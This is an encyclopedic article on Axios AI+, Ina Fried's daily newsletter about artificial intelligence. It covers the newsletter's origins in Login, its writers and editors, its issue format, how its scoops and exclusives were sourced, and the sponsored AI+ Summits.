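# Axios AI+, Ina Fried's daily newsletter on artificial intelligence

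## What Axios AI+ is, who writes it and how it replaced Login

Axios AI+ is a free weekday email newsletter about artificial intelligence from the American news company Axios. Ina Fried, the company's chief technology correspondent, has written it with changing co-writers since it began on 17 July 2023. It replaced Login, Fried's daily newsletter on the technology industry as a whole, which subscribers had received until the previous Friday. Axios kept the mailing list, changed the name and shifted most of the coverage to AI. On 20 November 2026, Axios' *Sign up for free newsletters* page described AI+ as "scoops on the AI revolution and transformative tech" from Fried, Madison Mills and Maria Curi.

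Axios publishes a website and dozens of newsletters, most of them free. Its co-founders include Jim VandeHei, the chief executive, and Mike Allen, who writes the morning newsletter Axios AM. In 2022 Cox Enterprises, an American conglomerate, agreed to buy the company at a valuation of $525 million, according to Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News (*Axios plans policy newsletters for tech, health care and energy*). Axios writers all use a house format called Smart Brevity, which consists of short items, bold labels such as "Why it matters", bullet points, and a word count at the top. An issue of AI+ is usually 1,100 to 1,250 words long, which Axios estimates takes four or five minutes to read.

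### Login, 2017 to 2023

Before starting Login, Fried spent a decade at the technology news site CNET and was then a founder and senior editor of Recode, a site covering Silicon Valley business. According to the podcast notes for Masters of Scale's *We read the AI fine print, so you don’t have to*, she has covered technology for nearly 30 years. On an old sign-up page, Axios advertised Login as a "smart take on technology from Silicon Valley & DC" by "the queerily prescient Ina Fried".

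Axios' debut issue of Login (2017) went out on Monday 13 March. In it, Fried said she wanted to break down the biggest technology news "and break news, too", and that each week would start with a short interview. The first guest was Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Little else in the issue touched on AI. Her colleague Dan Primack reported that Intel was about to buy Mobileye, an Israeli maker of self-driving technology, for about $15 billion. Fried's own sources told her that Uber had just had a record week for trips in the United States, amid its corporate troubles. David McCabe covered the candidates for a vacant seat at the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator.

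Six years later, in Axios' farewell issue of Login (14 July 2023), Fried went back to the Gates interview to judge how Login had done. She recalled that Gates had talked excitedly about Microsoft's work in AI and had repeated his warning that the United States was not investing enough to be ready for the next pandemic, both of which now looked "quite prescient". But he had also touted virtual and augmented reality, which had "yet to live up to the hype". She also faulted herself over 5G, because Login had "spilled a lot of ink" on it and the new cellular networks had arrived without changing very much.

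Fried's original email interview with Gates is milder than she remembered. In the full transcript, Axios' *Bill Gates on Trump, VR and his role at Microsoft*, Gates's excitement about AI is limited to one sentence on Microsoft's "cloud computing and AI" work and a mention of AI, alongside quantum computing, as one of several "next frontiers". On pandemics, Fried asked him about American budget cuts. He listed what the world still lacked, including a global warning and response system, better disease surveillance and more research money, and said he hoped the United States would continue to lead in health innovation. Fried left that answer out of the three excerpts in the newsletter email, so subscribers had to click through to the website to read it. Gates already thought full immersion in virtual reality was "impractical for daily life" and expected augmented and mixed reality to take the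 lead. Fried was therefore generous to him about AI and slightly unfair about virtual reality, though her complaint about augmented reality is fair.

The rest of her farewell describes the work of a general technology reporter. She had examined the privacy practices of Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Google and Axios itself. For the television series *Axios on HBO*, she had interviewed Tim Cook of Apple about regulation, Arvind Krishna of IBM about quantum computing and the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna about DNA editing. She had also covered the Tokyo Olympics, held without spectators, and reported from Denmark on sustainable Lego bricks. The list barely mentions AI, which suggests how much her job changed when the newsletter was renamed. Fried still reports on privacy, and her long-running series "What They Know About You" has since turned to the data policies of AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic,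 Meta and Google.

### What Axios promised for AI+, and what lasted

Axios made the change less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the last Login, Fried explained the change by saying that AI promised changes on the scale of the smartphone or the internet, and she called it an "industry hurricane". She planned to cover the companies and their products, the discoveries behind them, the people in charge, and "the many ways its innovations could go awry". In a more personal item, she wrote that covering technology meant tempering her enthusiasm with an awareness of its pitfalls, since it can isolate people as well as connect them and can automate human biases. The issue's main news story was already about AI. Sara Fischer, Axios's media reporter, described a two-year deal under which the Associated Press would license part of its text archive, going back to 1985, to OpenAI.

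The newsletter would also have three regular features. Human Intelligence would interview people at the forefront of AI, Prompt would review unusual or important AI products, and Flash Point would cover collisions between AI and "other political, social and economic forces". Axios reassured readers who had signed up for general technology news that it would "of course" continue to cover new products, social media conflicts and the power of the big technology companies.

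Within two weeks, for the AI+ issue of 28 July 2023, Fried sent a bot from the transcription company Otter.ai to a newsroom-wide Axios meeting in her place. She also took it to an interview with Lidiane Jones, then chief executive of Slack. She liked its summaries and found its transcripts good but not perfect. When she asked it to write a news story from the interview, it did "a decent job", though it wrongly gave her employer as Protocol. In keeping with the promise to look at how AI could go wrong, the review also covered her larger worry, which was how recording and mining every meeting would affect a workplace. She asked whether a bot that spoke for her, if Otter one day built one, would leave Axios with her or belong to the company.

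Human Intelligence was still running ten months after the launch. In the 10 May 2024 issue, Fried used the label for a conversation with Jen Easterly, the head of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, about how AI makes cybercrime easier for people with little skill. The Flash Point label does not appear in that issue or in those of 28 July 2023 and 29 April 2026. The April 2026 issue also has no Prompt or Human Intelligence item, though a single issue cannot prove that Axios dropped a feature. Two sections that the farewell did not mention, "Training data" (a list of brief news links) and "+ This" (a light item at the end), were in place by 28 July 2023 and still there in April 2026.

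The newsletter kept its promise to cover other technology at first, but less so over time. In July 2023 the second item of the Prompt issue was about four studies of Facebook and political polarisation. On 3 February 2025 Fried still led with a story unrelated to AI, another interview with Gates, about his memoir and his rivalry with Steve Jobs (Axios' AI+, 2025). But all four main items in the 29 April 2026 issue were about AI. They covered a $500 million commitment to computer models of biology by Biohub, the research nonprofit of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan; investors' reaction to OpenAI's missed revenue targets; Elon Musk's testimony against OpenAI; and OpenAI's new deal with Amazon.

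### The writers and editors

Fried's first partner on AI+ was Ryan Heath, who joined Axios in 2023 from Politico, where he wrote the Brussels Playbook newsletter. Before that, he was a speechwriter and technology spokesman at the European Commission. Fried and Heath took turns as host. Fried opened the issue of 19 July 2023, in the newsletter's first week, by saying she was "still getting used to the changes". The lead story, by Heath, was about Meta's Llama 2 model. Heath opened the issue of 25 July, which led with a story by Scott Rosenberg, who also edited the newsletter.

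Heath's last issue came out on 10 May 2024 and is the latest edition listed on his Axios author page, *Ryan Heath*. He told readers that he had "caught the AI bug" and was leaving for an AI startup, which he did not name. Roush reported in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI* that the legal technology company had hired him as head of communications. Heath left subscribers "in good hands here with Ina", and an undated Axios help page describes AI+ as a newsletter "with Ina Fried" and lists nobody else.

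Fried had a co-author again in February 2026, when Axios made Madison Mills a senior AI reporter and co-author of the newsletter, according to Roush (2026), in *Mills to cover AI for Axios*. Mills had joined Axios in June 2025 to cover markets, and had previously been an anchor at Yahoo Finance and worked for Bloomberg TV. Roush's announcement also named the technology policy reporters Ashley Gold and Maria Curi as part of the AI team. VandeHei had by then made AI one of three subjects on which Axios would concentrate, and promised to cover "the good, the bad and the ugly" of it. In an Axios AI+ issue later that month, Mills took over "+ This" while Fried travelled back from the Winter Olympics, and noted that a widely shared, gloomy essay about AI was by someone who had bet against some of the companies in it.

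Gold joined Axios in July 2020 after working at The Information, Politico and the BBC (Ahmed, 2020, *Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter*). By August 2026 she was leaving for the news site Semafor to become its senior technology correspondent, according to *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*, a WorldPing brief based on a Deadline report. That timing is consistent with Axios's sign-up line for AI+, which included her name in April 2026 but no longer did by November.

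The newsletter's editors have also changed. Rosenberg, a co-founder of the online magazine Salon, joined Axios as its technology editor in 2017, according to Talking Biz News. He edited both the last Login and the early issues of AI+. By May 2024 he shared the editing with Megan Morrone, and in April 2026 she was the only credited editor. Rosenberg was also managing editor of technology, overseeing coverage in Silicon Valley and Washington, and Axios' *Scott Rosenberg* (2026) page still gave him that title in February. In August 2026 Axios hired Bradley Olson from The Wall Street Journal as managing editor of artificial intelligence and technology coverage. Roush (2026) noted in *Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage* that Olson had recently overseen the Journal's reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic.

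### The other Axios newsletters that cover AI

Axios has always reported on AI outside AI+ as well, and for about a year AI+ had a sister newsletter. The background is Axios's subscription business, Axios Pro, which started in 2022 with news about deals. Axios then planned paid newsletters on technology, health and energy policy. On 4 August 2025 it told the policy subscribers in a note that it was bringing that coverage "out from behind the Pro paywall" and that the reporters would now write for its free newsletters. In *Axios’ Quiet Retreat* (2025), Oliver Darcy, who obtained the note for his media newsletter Status, called the move a stumble in Axios's attempt to make money from insider information in Washington.

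Less than six weeks later, on 12 September, Gold and Curi launched a free weekly, AI+ Government. The dates suggest that it was one result of the retreat from Pro, though Axios did not present it that way. In the first issue of *Axios AI+ Government*, Gold and Curi (2025) proposed to follow how lawmakers and regulators around the world were shaping AI and using it themselves. Their topics included government purchasing, job losses, export controls and the contest between state and federal rules. The issue opened with an interview with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, and an account of Anthropic's plan to double its staff in Washington. The newsletter had its own editors, Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather. Gold and Curi described their beat as AI "colliding with government", which is close to what Fried had promised from Flash Point two years before, so the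 idea seems to have lasted longer than the Flash Point name.

The new weekly replaced AI+ on Fridays, when AI+ had come out in 2023 and 2024. Fried's author page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, lists March 2026 editions for Thursday the 19th and Monday the 23rd but none in between. When a public holiday moved the policy newsletter to a Thursday that June, Axios' AI+ Government issue of 18 June 2026 included a note that AI+ would return on Monday. The arrangement seems to have ended that summer. AI+ Government was still coming out on 10 July, when Axios' AI+ Government (2026) covered Washington's growing part in the release of new models. By Friday 2 October, AI+ was coming out on Fridays again, and that day's issue, Fried and Mills (2026), *AI's rebellion phase*, led with a story by Curi about researchers at OpenAI and other companies challenging their executives. Axios' November sign-up page no longer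 offered AI+ Government and listed Curi with Fried and Mills under AI+.

Axios has had a cybersecurity newsletter for almost as long as it has existed. Joe Uchill started Codebook two weeks after the first Login, and Sam Sabin now writes the weekly Future of Cybersecurity. Cybersecurity overlaps more and more with Fried's subject, as the Easterly interview shows.

The team's biggest stories also appear in Allen's Axios AM, which covers general news. As early as 30 July 2023, *Axios AM* led with Rosenberg's article on why the builders of AI systems often cannot explain how those systems behave, introduced by Pandey (2023). On 24 November 2026, it led with Mills's report on unease among employees at the top AI companies, which drew on more than two dozen sources. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) credited her as "co-author of our weekday Axios AI+".

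The founders also publish their own writing about AI in AM, where it can appear beside work by Fried's team. The 9 June 2026 issue opened with a scoop by Gold and Curi on White House negotiations over a federal law to override state AI laws. A long first-person piece by VandeHei about his year of using AI "obsessively" ran directly below it. He had written another version for Axios C-Suite, his newsletter for chief executives. He and Allen also write Behind the Curtain, a column separate from AI+ in which they often make arguments about AI. Readers of AM can tell only from the byline whether an AI story came from Fried's team or from the men who run the company.

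## How an issue is put together and how its scoops are reported

An issue of AI+ opens with a line or two from whoever is hosting, followed by the word count and reading time. The main story runs under the heading "1 big thing". After it come two or three shorter reports, then usually the "Training data" links and "+ This". Urgent news can go above all of that. On 18 May 2026 Axios opened the issue with an alert by Gold about a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of President Trump asked him to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release.

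### The issue of 2 October 2026

Mills hosted the issue of Friday 2 October 2026 and greeted readers with a note about the finale of the TV show *Big Brother*. Fried and Mills gave its length as 1,250 words, a 4.5-minute read, and Curi's lead story took up a little under half of it.

Fried wrote the second item, an interview with Bernadette Meehan, who had become chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, that January. Meehan told her that Wikipedia's page views fell 8% in 2025 and that some AI companies would not pay for the foundation's high-volume data service. Fried checked that complaint against Wikimedia's public list of customers, which includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity but not OpenAI or Anthropic. She added that Wikimedia keeps other agreements private, so those two companies may still pay, and that both declined to comment.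 The item is carefully reported for its length, but Meehan is its only source for a link between AI and the fall in page views.

Zachary Basu, from outside the AI+ team, wrote the third item, "Trump, Big AI go all-in together". In June, he had reported on California's slow vote count for Axios AM.

The issue of 10 February 2026 had the usual ending. Under "Training data", Axios reported four pieces of news in one sentence each, with links to The Information, Reuters, Harvard Business Review and its own website. The next item, "+ This", was about Fried watching the American women's hockey team beat Switzerland 5–0 at the Winter Olympics. The issue ended with thanks to two editors and a copy editor.

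### Curi's lead, signpost by signpost

Curi wrote about the power of researchers inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. She opened by claiming that a "small cadre" of them was challenging executives, shaping policy and complicating negotiations with Washington. She did not say how many researchers she meant, and she named only one, Jacob Coxon, who had already resigned from Anthropic.

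Curi wrote under "Why it matters" that it was an open question whether top researchers or their bosses were doing more to shape the national debate on AI. Under "The big picture", she predicted that any deal the companies made, with the Trump administration or with one another, would also need their scientists' approval. She cited nobody for this prediction, and it reads as her own inference.

Curi used the next two signposts, "Behind the scenes" and "The trouble is", to explain why the researchers have leverage. Many of the labs began as idealistic research groups, and they depend on very scarce specialists. She linked to Wall Street Journal coverage of pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. She also noted that the companies let researchers post fairly freely on X.

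Most of the evidence came under "Zoom in". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Curi linked to The New York Times as the source. OpenAI had also recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. These are public acts, but the claim that staff caused the policy change rests on unnamed "researchers and employees", who were describing their own influence. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions follow from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it is advancing.

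"Yes, but" covered the limits of dissent, noting that OpenAI had fired three employees the day before for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Under "Friction point", unnamed sources said policymakers were frustrated with companies that supported regulation at some moments and opposed it at others. Under "Reality check", unnamed people offered a rival explanation, saying executives had also been adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents. This matters to the argument because executives worried about voters might have moved towards regulation without any pressure from staff.

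In "Zoom out", Curi turned to other companies. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and several of Coxon's former colleagues had publicly endorsed his criticism of Anthropic. She also wrote that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but gave no source for this and no reply from Anthropic. In "The bottom line", she concluded that some researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Her evidence makes it likely that staff influenced some of OpenAI's decisions, but the comparison with the two chief executives is her own judgement, and the story includes no measure of their relative influence.

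The website carried a slightly longer version of the same report, titled *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). In it, Curi quoted a source close to the administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, called the company an incredible partner and pointed to an accord it had just signed with the president. The newsletter left out both remarks, so its readers learned that Washington was frustrated but not that the White House had disputed the point. It also dropped an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, and three links to earlier Axios stories. Neither version includes a response from the three people OpenAI fired.

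About twelve hours later, Semafor published an exclusive on the same subject by a freelance reporter, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). It draws on internal OpenAI Slack messages and begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a company blog post for staff. Messages written during an argument are better evidence of why Brockman backed down than the later recollections of people who may want the credit. Semafor's standard format also puts the reporter's opinion and the case against it under separate headings, whereas Curi gives her verdict in the same voice as her facts.

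### The same newsletter in July 2023

The issue of 26 July 2023, from the newsletter's second week, was almost the same length, at 1,266 words. Axios led with Fried's report on Amazon's plans for its voice assistant, Alexa. Heath then reported the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third item covered Microsoft's quarterly results, in which revenue rose 8% to $56.2 billion, and "+ This" was about mustard-flavoured Skittles.

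Nearly everything in that issue came from companies on the record, through an Amazon executive, a Google spokesperson, a joint statement and an earnings report. The item on the new forum had one sentence of criticism, which came from unnamed critics and concerned earlier promises the companies had made to the White House. By October 2026 the newsletter was covering control of the labs, payment for the data they use and their relations with the president, and its lead story relied much more on anonymous sources. Reporting on disputes inside companies probably requires such sources, since employees who talk can lose their jobs.

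Two issues are a small sample, but other lead stories from 2026 fit the change in subject. The 18 May issue led with public hostility to AI, and on 29 June Axios led with a split among Trump's pro-AI supporters over national security. The newsletter still carried product news, and the February issue had items on advertising in ChatGPT and a new coding startup. Length has changed less. In a sample of nine issues from 2023 to 2026, length ranged from 1,011 words (11 March 2026, by Axios's count) to 1,328 (20 September 2023).

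### Exclusives

Axios uses "Scoop" for news it says its reporters obtained first, and "Exclusive" for material that nobody else has when it is published. An exclusive often begins with its subject offering an interview or an announcement to one outlet. On 16 October 2026, for example, Axios' *Technology* (2026) page carried an exclusive by Nathan Bomey, a business reporter, in which the finance chief of Amazon Web Services said that the boom in AI spending was sustainable. Bomey mentioned investors' fears of a bubble, but the exclusive material was the opinion of an executive whose company sells much of what that spending buys.

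The Alexa story of July 2023 had neither label and is hard to classify. Fried used the phrase "Axios has learned", which usually signals a scoop, but she also quoted Dave Limp, the Amazon executive in charge of devices. She reported that Amazon would give Alexa generative AI, that the first signs would appear at an event on 20 September, and that fuller versions would take until the next year "and beyond". Amazon did demonstrate the new Alexa at the September event, and it began releasing it to customers, as Alexa+, in 2025.

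On the morning of that Amazon event, the AI+ issue carried an exclusive by Heath on the AI plan of Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for the Republican presidential nomination. Axios reported it was the first such plan from any candidate in the race. Hurd wanted developers of powerful AI models to obtain a permit, as operators of nuclear power plants must, and he compared the coming competition with China to the Cold War. Heath quoted the plan directly, so there is little doubt about its contents. He quoted no outside expert on whether it would work, but he noted that Hurd, who left the race less than three weeks later, had missed both primary debates and had never passed 1% in national polls.

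Axios also printed a correction directly under the story. Heath had written that Hurd chaired the first hearing on AI in Congress, but it was only the first in the House of Representatives; the Senate had held one in 2016. The small mistake exaggerated the "deep AI credentials" that Heath had given as the reason to take notice of the plan.

Fried's lead that day happened to be a memo on how newsrooms should use AI, and it contains a good test for exclusives. She wrote that a chatbot can summarise an interview passably but cannot tell whether the speaker is a leading expert, out of their depth or "promoting an agenda", so the reporter has to judge that.

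In an exclusive on 2 June 2025, Axios announced the launch of GridFree AI, a startup founded by former Microsoft and BP executives to build data centres with their own gas power and batteries. The company had raised $5 million. Axios gave no figure for the promised "very high efficiency", and the claim that the technology "dramatically" shortens construction came from the company. The executive chairman, Ralph Alexander, compared the product to Lego. The item cited no customers, engineers or competitors. Its "Reality check" was two sentences saying that new hardware is difficult and competition is intense, which would be true of almost any company in the field.

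The "Exclusive" label marks news that Axios had first, but it makes little difference to the reporting. In February 2026 AI+ covered the launch of Entire, a coding startup run by Thomas Dohmke, the former head of GitHub. The item had no "Exclusive" in its headline, but it included details of a $60 million investment and several quotations that Dohmke gave to Axios. He was the only source quoted, as Alexander was in the GridFree item.

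### Scoops

Fried's report on OpenAI and Helion Energy, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, is a useful case because much of it can now be compared with later reporting. *Scoop: OpenAI bets on Altman-backed fusion startup* (2026), published by Axios on 23 March, reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion, in which Altman is a large investor. OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's output, starting at 12.5%. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The story also reported that Altman had left Helion's board and was staying out of the negotiations.

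Fried disclosed that all of this came from one unnamed person, and she warned that the talks covered only a basic framework, with many conditions still to meet. OpenAI declined to comment.

Altman confirmed part of the story the same day. Lamba (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, reported for Reuters that Altman had announced his departure from the board, said he would recuse himself from any deal and described the companies as exploring work together "at significant scale". Helion said only that it had announced no customers beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor. The best support for the quantities is Power Magazine's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*, which attributed the 2030 and 2035 figures to its own sources. This may not be independent confirmation, because the article lists much the same investors as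 Fried's and puts her word for Altman's stake, "sizable", in quotation marks.

The talks between OpenAI and Helion had not led to a contract by June, when *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) still listed agreements only with Microsoft and Nucor, and described OpenAI and Helion as starting to explore a partnership. Fried's reporting of the talks therefore holds up better than her headline, in which OpenAI "bets on" Helion.

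The larger weakness is that Fried passed on the numbers without working through them. For 12.5% of Helion's output to equal 5 gigawatts in 2030, the company would need to produce 40 gigawatts, about as much as 40 large nuclear reactors. Her own story mentioned that Helion's contract with Microsoft was for 50 megawatts, a hundredth of OpenAI's 2030 share. She did close by asking whether Helion could reach a basic scientific milestone in time. In September her colleague Alan Neuhauser (2026) covered the doubts at much greater length in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, an article for Axios Pro subscribers. He quoted a Helion executive who said that "in no universe" would its first plant reach the full 50 megawatts in 2028, and that full power would come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist who calls himself a pessimist about fusion, told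 him that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion disputes such criticism and argues that its design recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

The policy scoops have firmer sourcing, partly because politicians' offices are more willing to confirm things. In June 2026, Gold and Curi reported on talks in which the White House would support bills to protect children online and combat deepfakes in exchange for preemption, the federal override of state AI laws. Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) attributed the talks to what "Axios has learned", but a spokesperson for Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also confirmed that she was leading them and named the bills involved. A White House official said only that it "continues to proactively engage". It was therefore well established on the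 day of publication that talks were happening, but the claim that Blackburn was leading them came from her own office, which had a reason to present her as the leader.

The news also changed the story. Days earlier, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had reported that Republican efforts to override state laws quickly "appear to have lost momentum". Gold and Curi were measured about their scoop, ending with a warning that a deal would be hard to finish before Congress's August recess in an election year.

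Documents can make a scoop stronger still. For Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), published in November, reporters had seen a draft of the order and a summary of it. The draft proposed legal challenges to state laws and conditions on federal grants, and Axios cautioned that the text could change. Trump signed an order containing both measures the next month. The evidence was weaker for Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026), published in April, which covered the administration's contacts with Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee who had proposed AI bills. The story's key word, "pressure", came from unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, some of whom thought the contacts inappropriate. Readers cannot tell how far those sources were describing a threat and how far ordinary lobbying.

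### Product tests and "What They Know About You"

Fried uses products in her own work to review them, so her reviews need no anonymous sources. In a typical test in 2023, she sent Otter.ai's meeting bot to the newsroom meeting and had it record a talk at Axios while she was on television. Axios divided the review into "The good", "The bad" and "My bigger concerns", and gave the prices of the paid plans. Fried also warned that users who were careless with Otter's settings could share a recording, its transcript and even their questions to the chatbot with everyone in the meeting.

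The review is based on one person's trial over a few days. Fried did not run a competing product on the same meetings or count the errors in the transcripts, so her verdict on them is an impression. She kept using it, and mentioned Otter as part of her routine in the September newsroom memo. Her June 2026 piece on Apple's new Siri, from the company's developer conference, is closer to a news report. She judged that Apple was finally delivering the assistant it had promised two years earlier, but only after its rivals had moved on to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

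"What They Know About You" looks at privacy from the same consumer's perspective. For the edition on AI products, Fried read the makers' privacy and data-sharing policies. She discussed the edition with the host Rana el Kaliouby on a podcast from Masters of Scale, including why personal data matters to the companies' business models and how they are getting more of it. Few users read these policies, so it is useful when a reporter does. But a policy only sets out what a company allows itself to do with people's data. A reporter would need technical tests, internal documents or court records to learn what the company actually does.

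### The case for and against the short format

The best argument for the format is that busy people will finish it. In under five minutes on 2 October, a subscriber could learn about a conflict inside OpenAI, a threat to Wikipedia's finances and the president's dealings with the industry. The fixed labels also prompt writers to include an objection, and the strongest reason to doubt Curi's thesis appeared under "Reality check". The newsletter credits competitors for their work with links under "Training data".

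The labels can also make an item look more thoroughly reported than it is. GridFree's "Reality check" contained no check, and Curi's "Behind the scenes" was general background on how the labs began. Keeping items short also encourages neat categories. The lead of 10 February 2026 divided AI chief executives into cautious researchers and entrepreneurs who "want to move fast and break things", and placed Elon Musk with the entrepreneurs, immediately followed by a note in brackets that he argues for slowing AI down.

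Axios can fairly answer that the email is only a starting point and the website has more. Fried's Wikimedia item ended with a "Keep reading" link to the full interview. Curi's lead had no such link, even though the newsletter had cut the White House's reply from her story.

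## The AI+ Summits, their sponsors and Axios's business ties to AI companies

Axios also runs the AI+ Summits, a series of half-day conferences where its journalists interview executives, politicians and researchers on stage. The newsletter reports on what the speakers say. Some of the companies that pay to sponsor the summits are ones that Fried and her colleagues cover.

Axios held the first summit in San Francisco on 8 November 2023, less than four months after the newsletter began. The next day's issue led with Rosenberg's account, in which the speakers agreed on little except that AI was at an early stage. Tom Siebel, who runs the software company C3.ai, told Heath there was no reason to assume that OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook or Google would win. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta showed Fried some new Instagram filters. Justine Bateman, an author and actor who advised the Hollywood actors' union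 on AI, wanted no generative AI in entertainment. Later that month Axios took the summit to Washington, where the speakers included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security. Fried discussed their remarks with Tammy Haddad in a podcast, *AI+ with Axios chief technology correspondent Ina Fried* (Haddad, 2023).

By 2025 Axios also held summits in New York. That year's series ended in San Francisco on 4 December, when Allen interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (Axios, 2025). Hassabis said some parts of AI were "probably in a bubble", and Axios repeated the remark in a later issue of AI+ about the risk of a crash. The 2026 summits were in Washington on 25 March, New York on 3 June and San Francisco on 3 December.

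### How a summit works

Guests must request an invitation. For the December 2026 summit, Axios (2026) admitted only people with a confirmed registration and photo identification. Others can watch online. On its events page, Axios tells potential sponsors that 66% of its audience are directors or more senior and 15% are top executives.

The stage programme is short. In Washington in March 2026, it ran from 2.10pm to 5pm, followed by a two-hour reception. Axios's programme for the day listed 15 people, which leaves just over 11 minutes each if nobody shared a slot. Eight were listed for the main interviews, three for product demonstrations and four under a separate heading, "View from the Top".

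Axios reporters conduct the main summit interviews and then quote them in the newsletter. At the September 2025 summit in Washington, Fried interviewed Senator Mark Kelly, Gold interviewed Representative Ro Khanna and Curi interviewed Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser. The next day's lead story included all three conversations. AI+ readers hear from people they might not otherwise hear from, but Axios's events business also supplies much of the newsletter on those days. The first two items in each of the 18 September 2025 and 26 March 2026 issues came from the summit stage.

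Axios sometimes labels remarks made at its own events "Exclusive". In March it used the label for an interview with Craig Martell, the chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, who predicted that people and machines would fight wars together. Martell said this in front of an audience, so the interview was exclusive only in the sense that Axios hosted the event.

### Amodei's 25%

VandeHei opened the Washington summit of 17 September 2025 by interviewing Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders. He asked Amodei for his p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well".

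The first figure became the headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI*, which defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. That definition is narrower than Amodei's words, which could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a disastrous war. He was probably speaking loosely, since his two figures add up to 100% and exclude a mediocre outcome. Axios noted that he had given 25% before, and on a podcast in 2023 he had given a range of 10% to 25%.

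The next morning's issue of AI+, on 18 September, left out the 25% figure, as did the website's summary of the summit. The newsletter led with jobs and quoted Amodei's suggestion that "you might want to tax the AI companies" to support people who lose their work. Clark added that disruption on the scale they expected within five years would need a policy response. In the second item, about China, Amodei said that selling advanced chips there was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed.

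That choice is defensible, since Congress can debate a tax on AI companies and the percentage was old. But readers who relied on AI+ would not have learned that the head of a frontier lab had told a room of Washington officials he saw a one-in-four chance of disaster.

### Gates and the weekly cyberattack

Fried interviewed Bill Gates in San Francisco on 3 December 2026, nearly ten years after he was the first guest in Login. Her colleague Julianna Bragg wrote the article, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026). Gates said he would be "stunned" by any week in the next several years without a significant cyber event in the news. He expected the world to rely on AI to watch for such attacks and protect power grids and financial systems. He also called it a misconception that these systems have an "off switch", because turning them off could cut power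 to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences.

Bragg contrasted this with Gates's position three years earlier, when he wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable". She did not print Fried's questions, so readers cannot tell whether Gates raised the "off switch" himself or was correcting a suggestion from Fried. She also paraphrased Gates as hoping that a string of incidents would get the United States to "wake up" and "work with state-of-the-art models around the world", which could mean cooperating with foreign governments, foreign developers or both.

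Gates's forecast is weaker than the headline suggests. Serious breaches were already frequent news before 2026, and he gave no measure of how much worse they would become. Other outlets still picked up the story quickly. Bragg's article went online just after 6pm in San Francisco, while the summit was still going on. Newpost.gr's *Μπιλ Γκέιτς* (2026) appeared in Greece a little over five hours later. ENIKOS's *Μπιλ Γκέιτς* (2026), also from Greece, mentioned the missing off switch in its headline. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu ran in Pakistan as The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates warns significant cyberattacks could make headlines every week* (2026).

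International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns Major AI-Powered Cyberattacks Could Make Headlines Every Week* (2026) changed the claim slightly by calling the attacks "AI-powered" in its headline, a qualification missing from the sentence that Bragg quoted. Three days later, Fortune's *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection is like ‘buying a fire* (Pringle, 2026) used the same sentence Bragg had quoted, alongside a complaint from the head of JPMorgan Chase about buying protection from the companies that create the danger.

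Axios had also announced Nate Soares for the same programme, alongside Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and Liz Reid, the head of Google Search. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The invitation came less than three months after the public argument over extinction in September, and it shows that Axios was willing to host a speaker who thinks the leading companies should not be building advanced AI. Bragg's article on Gates does not mention Soares.

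### Optimism and fear in Washington, March 2026

In its 26 March issue, Axios described the previous day's summit as a clash between "Silicon Valley confidence and Washington anxiety". Most of the confidence came from Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, who called AI an "equalizer" and a "transformation of humanity". She urged rival companies to cooperate on shared values around safety, and said the country would need 500,000 more electricians within two years to build the infrastructure.

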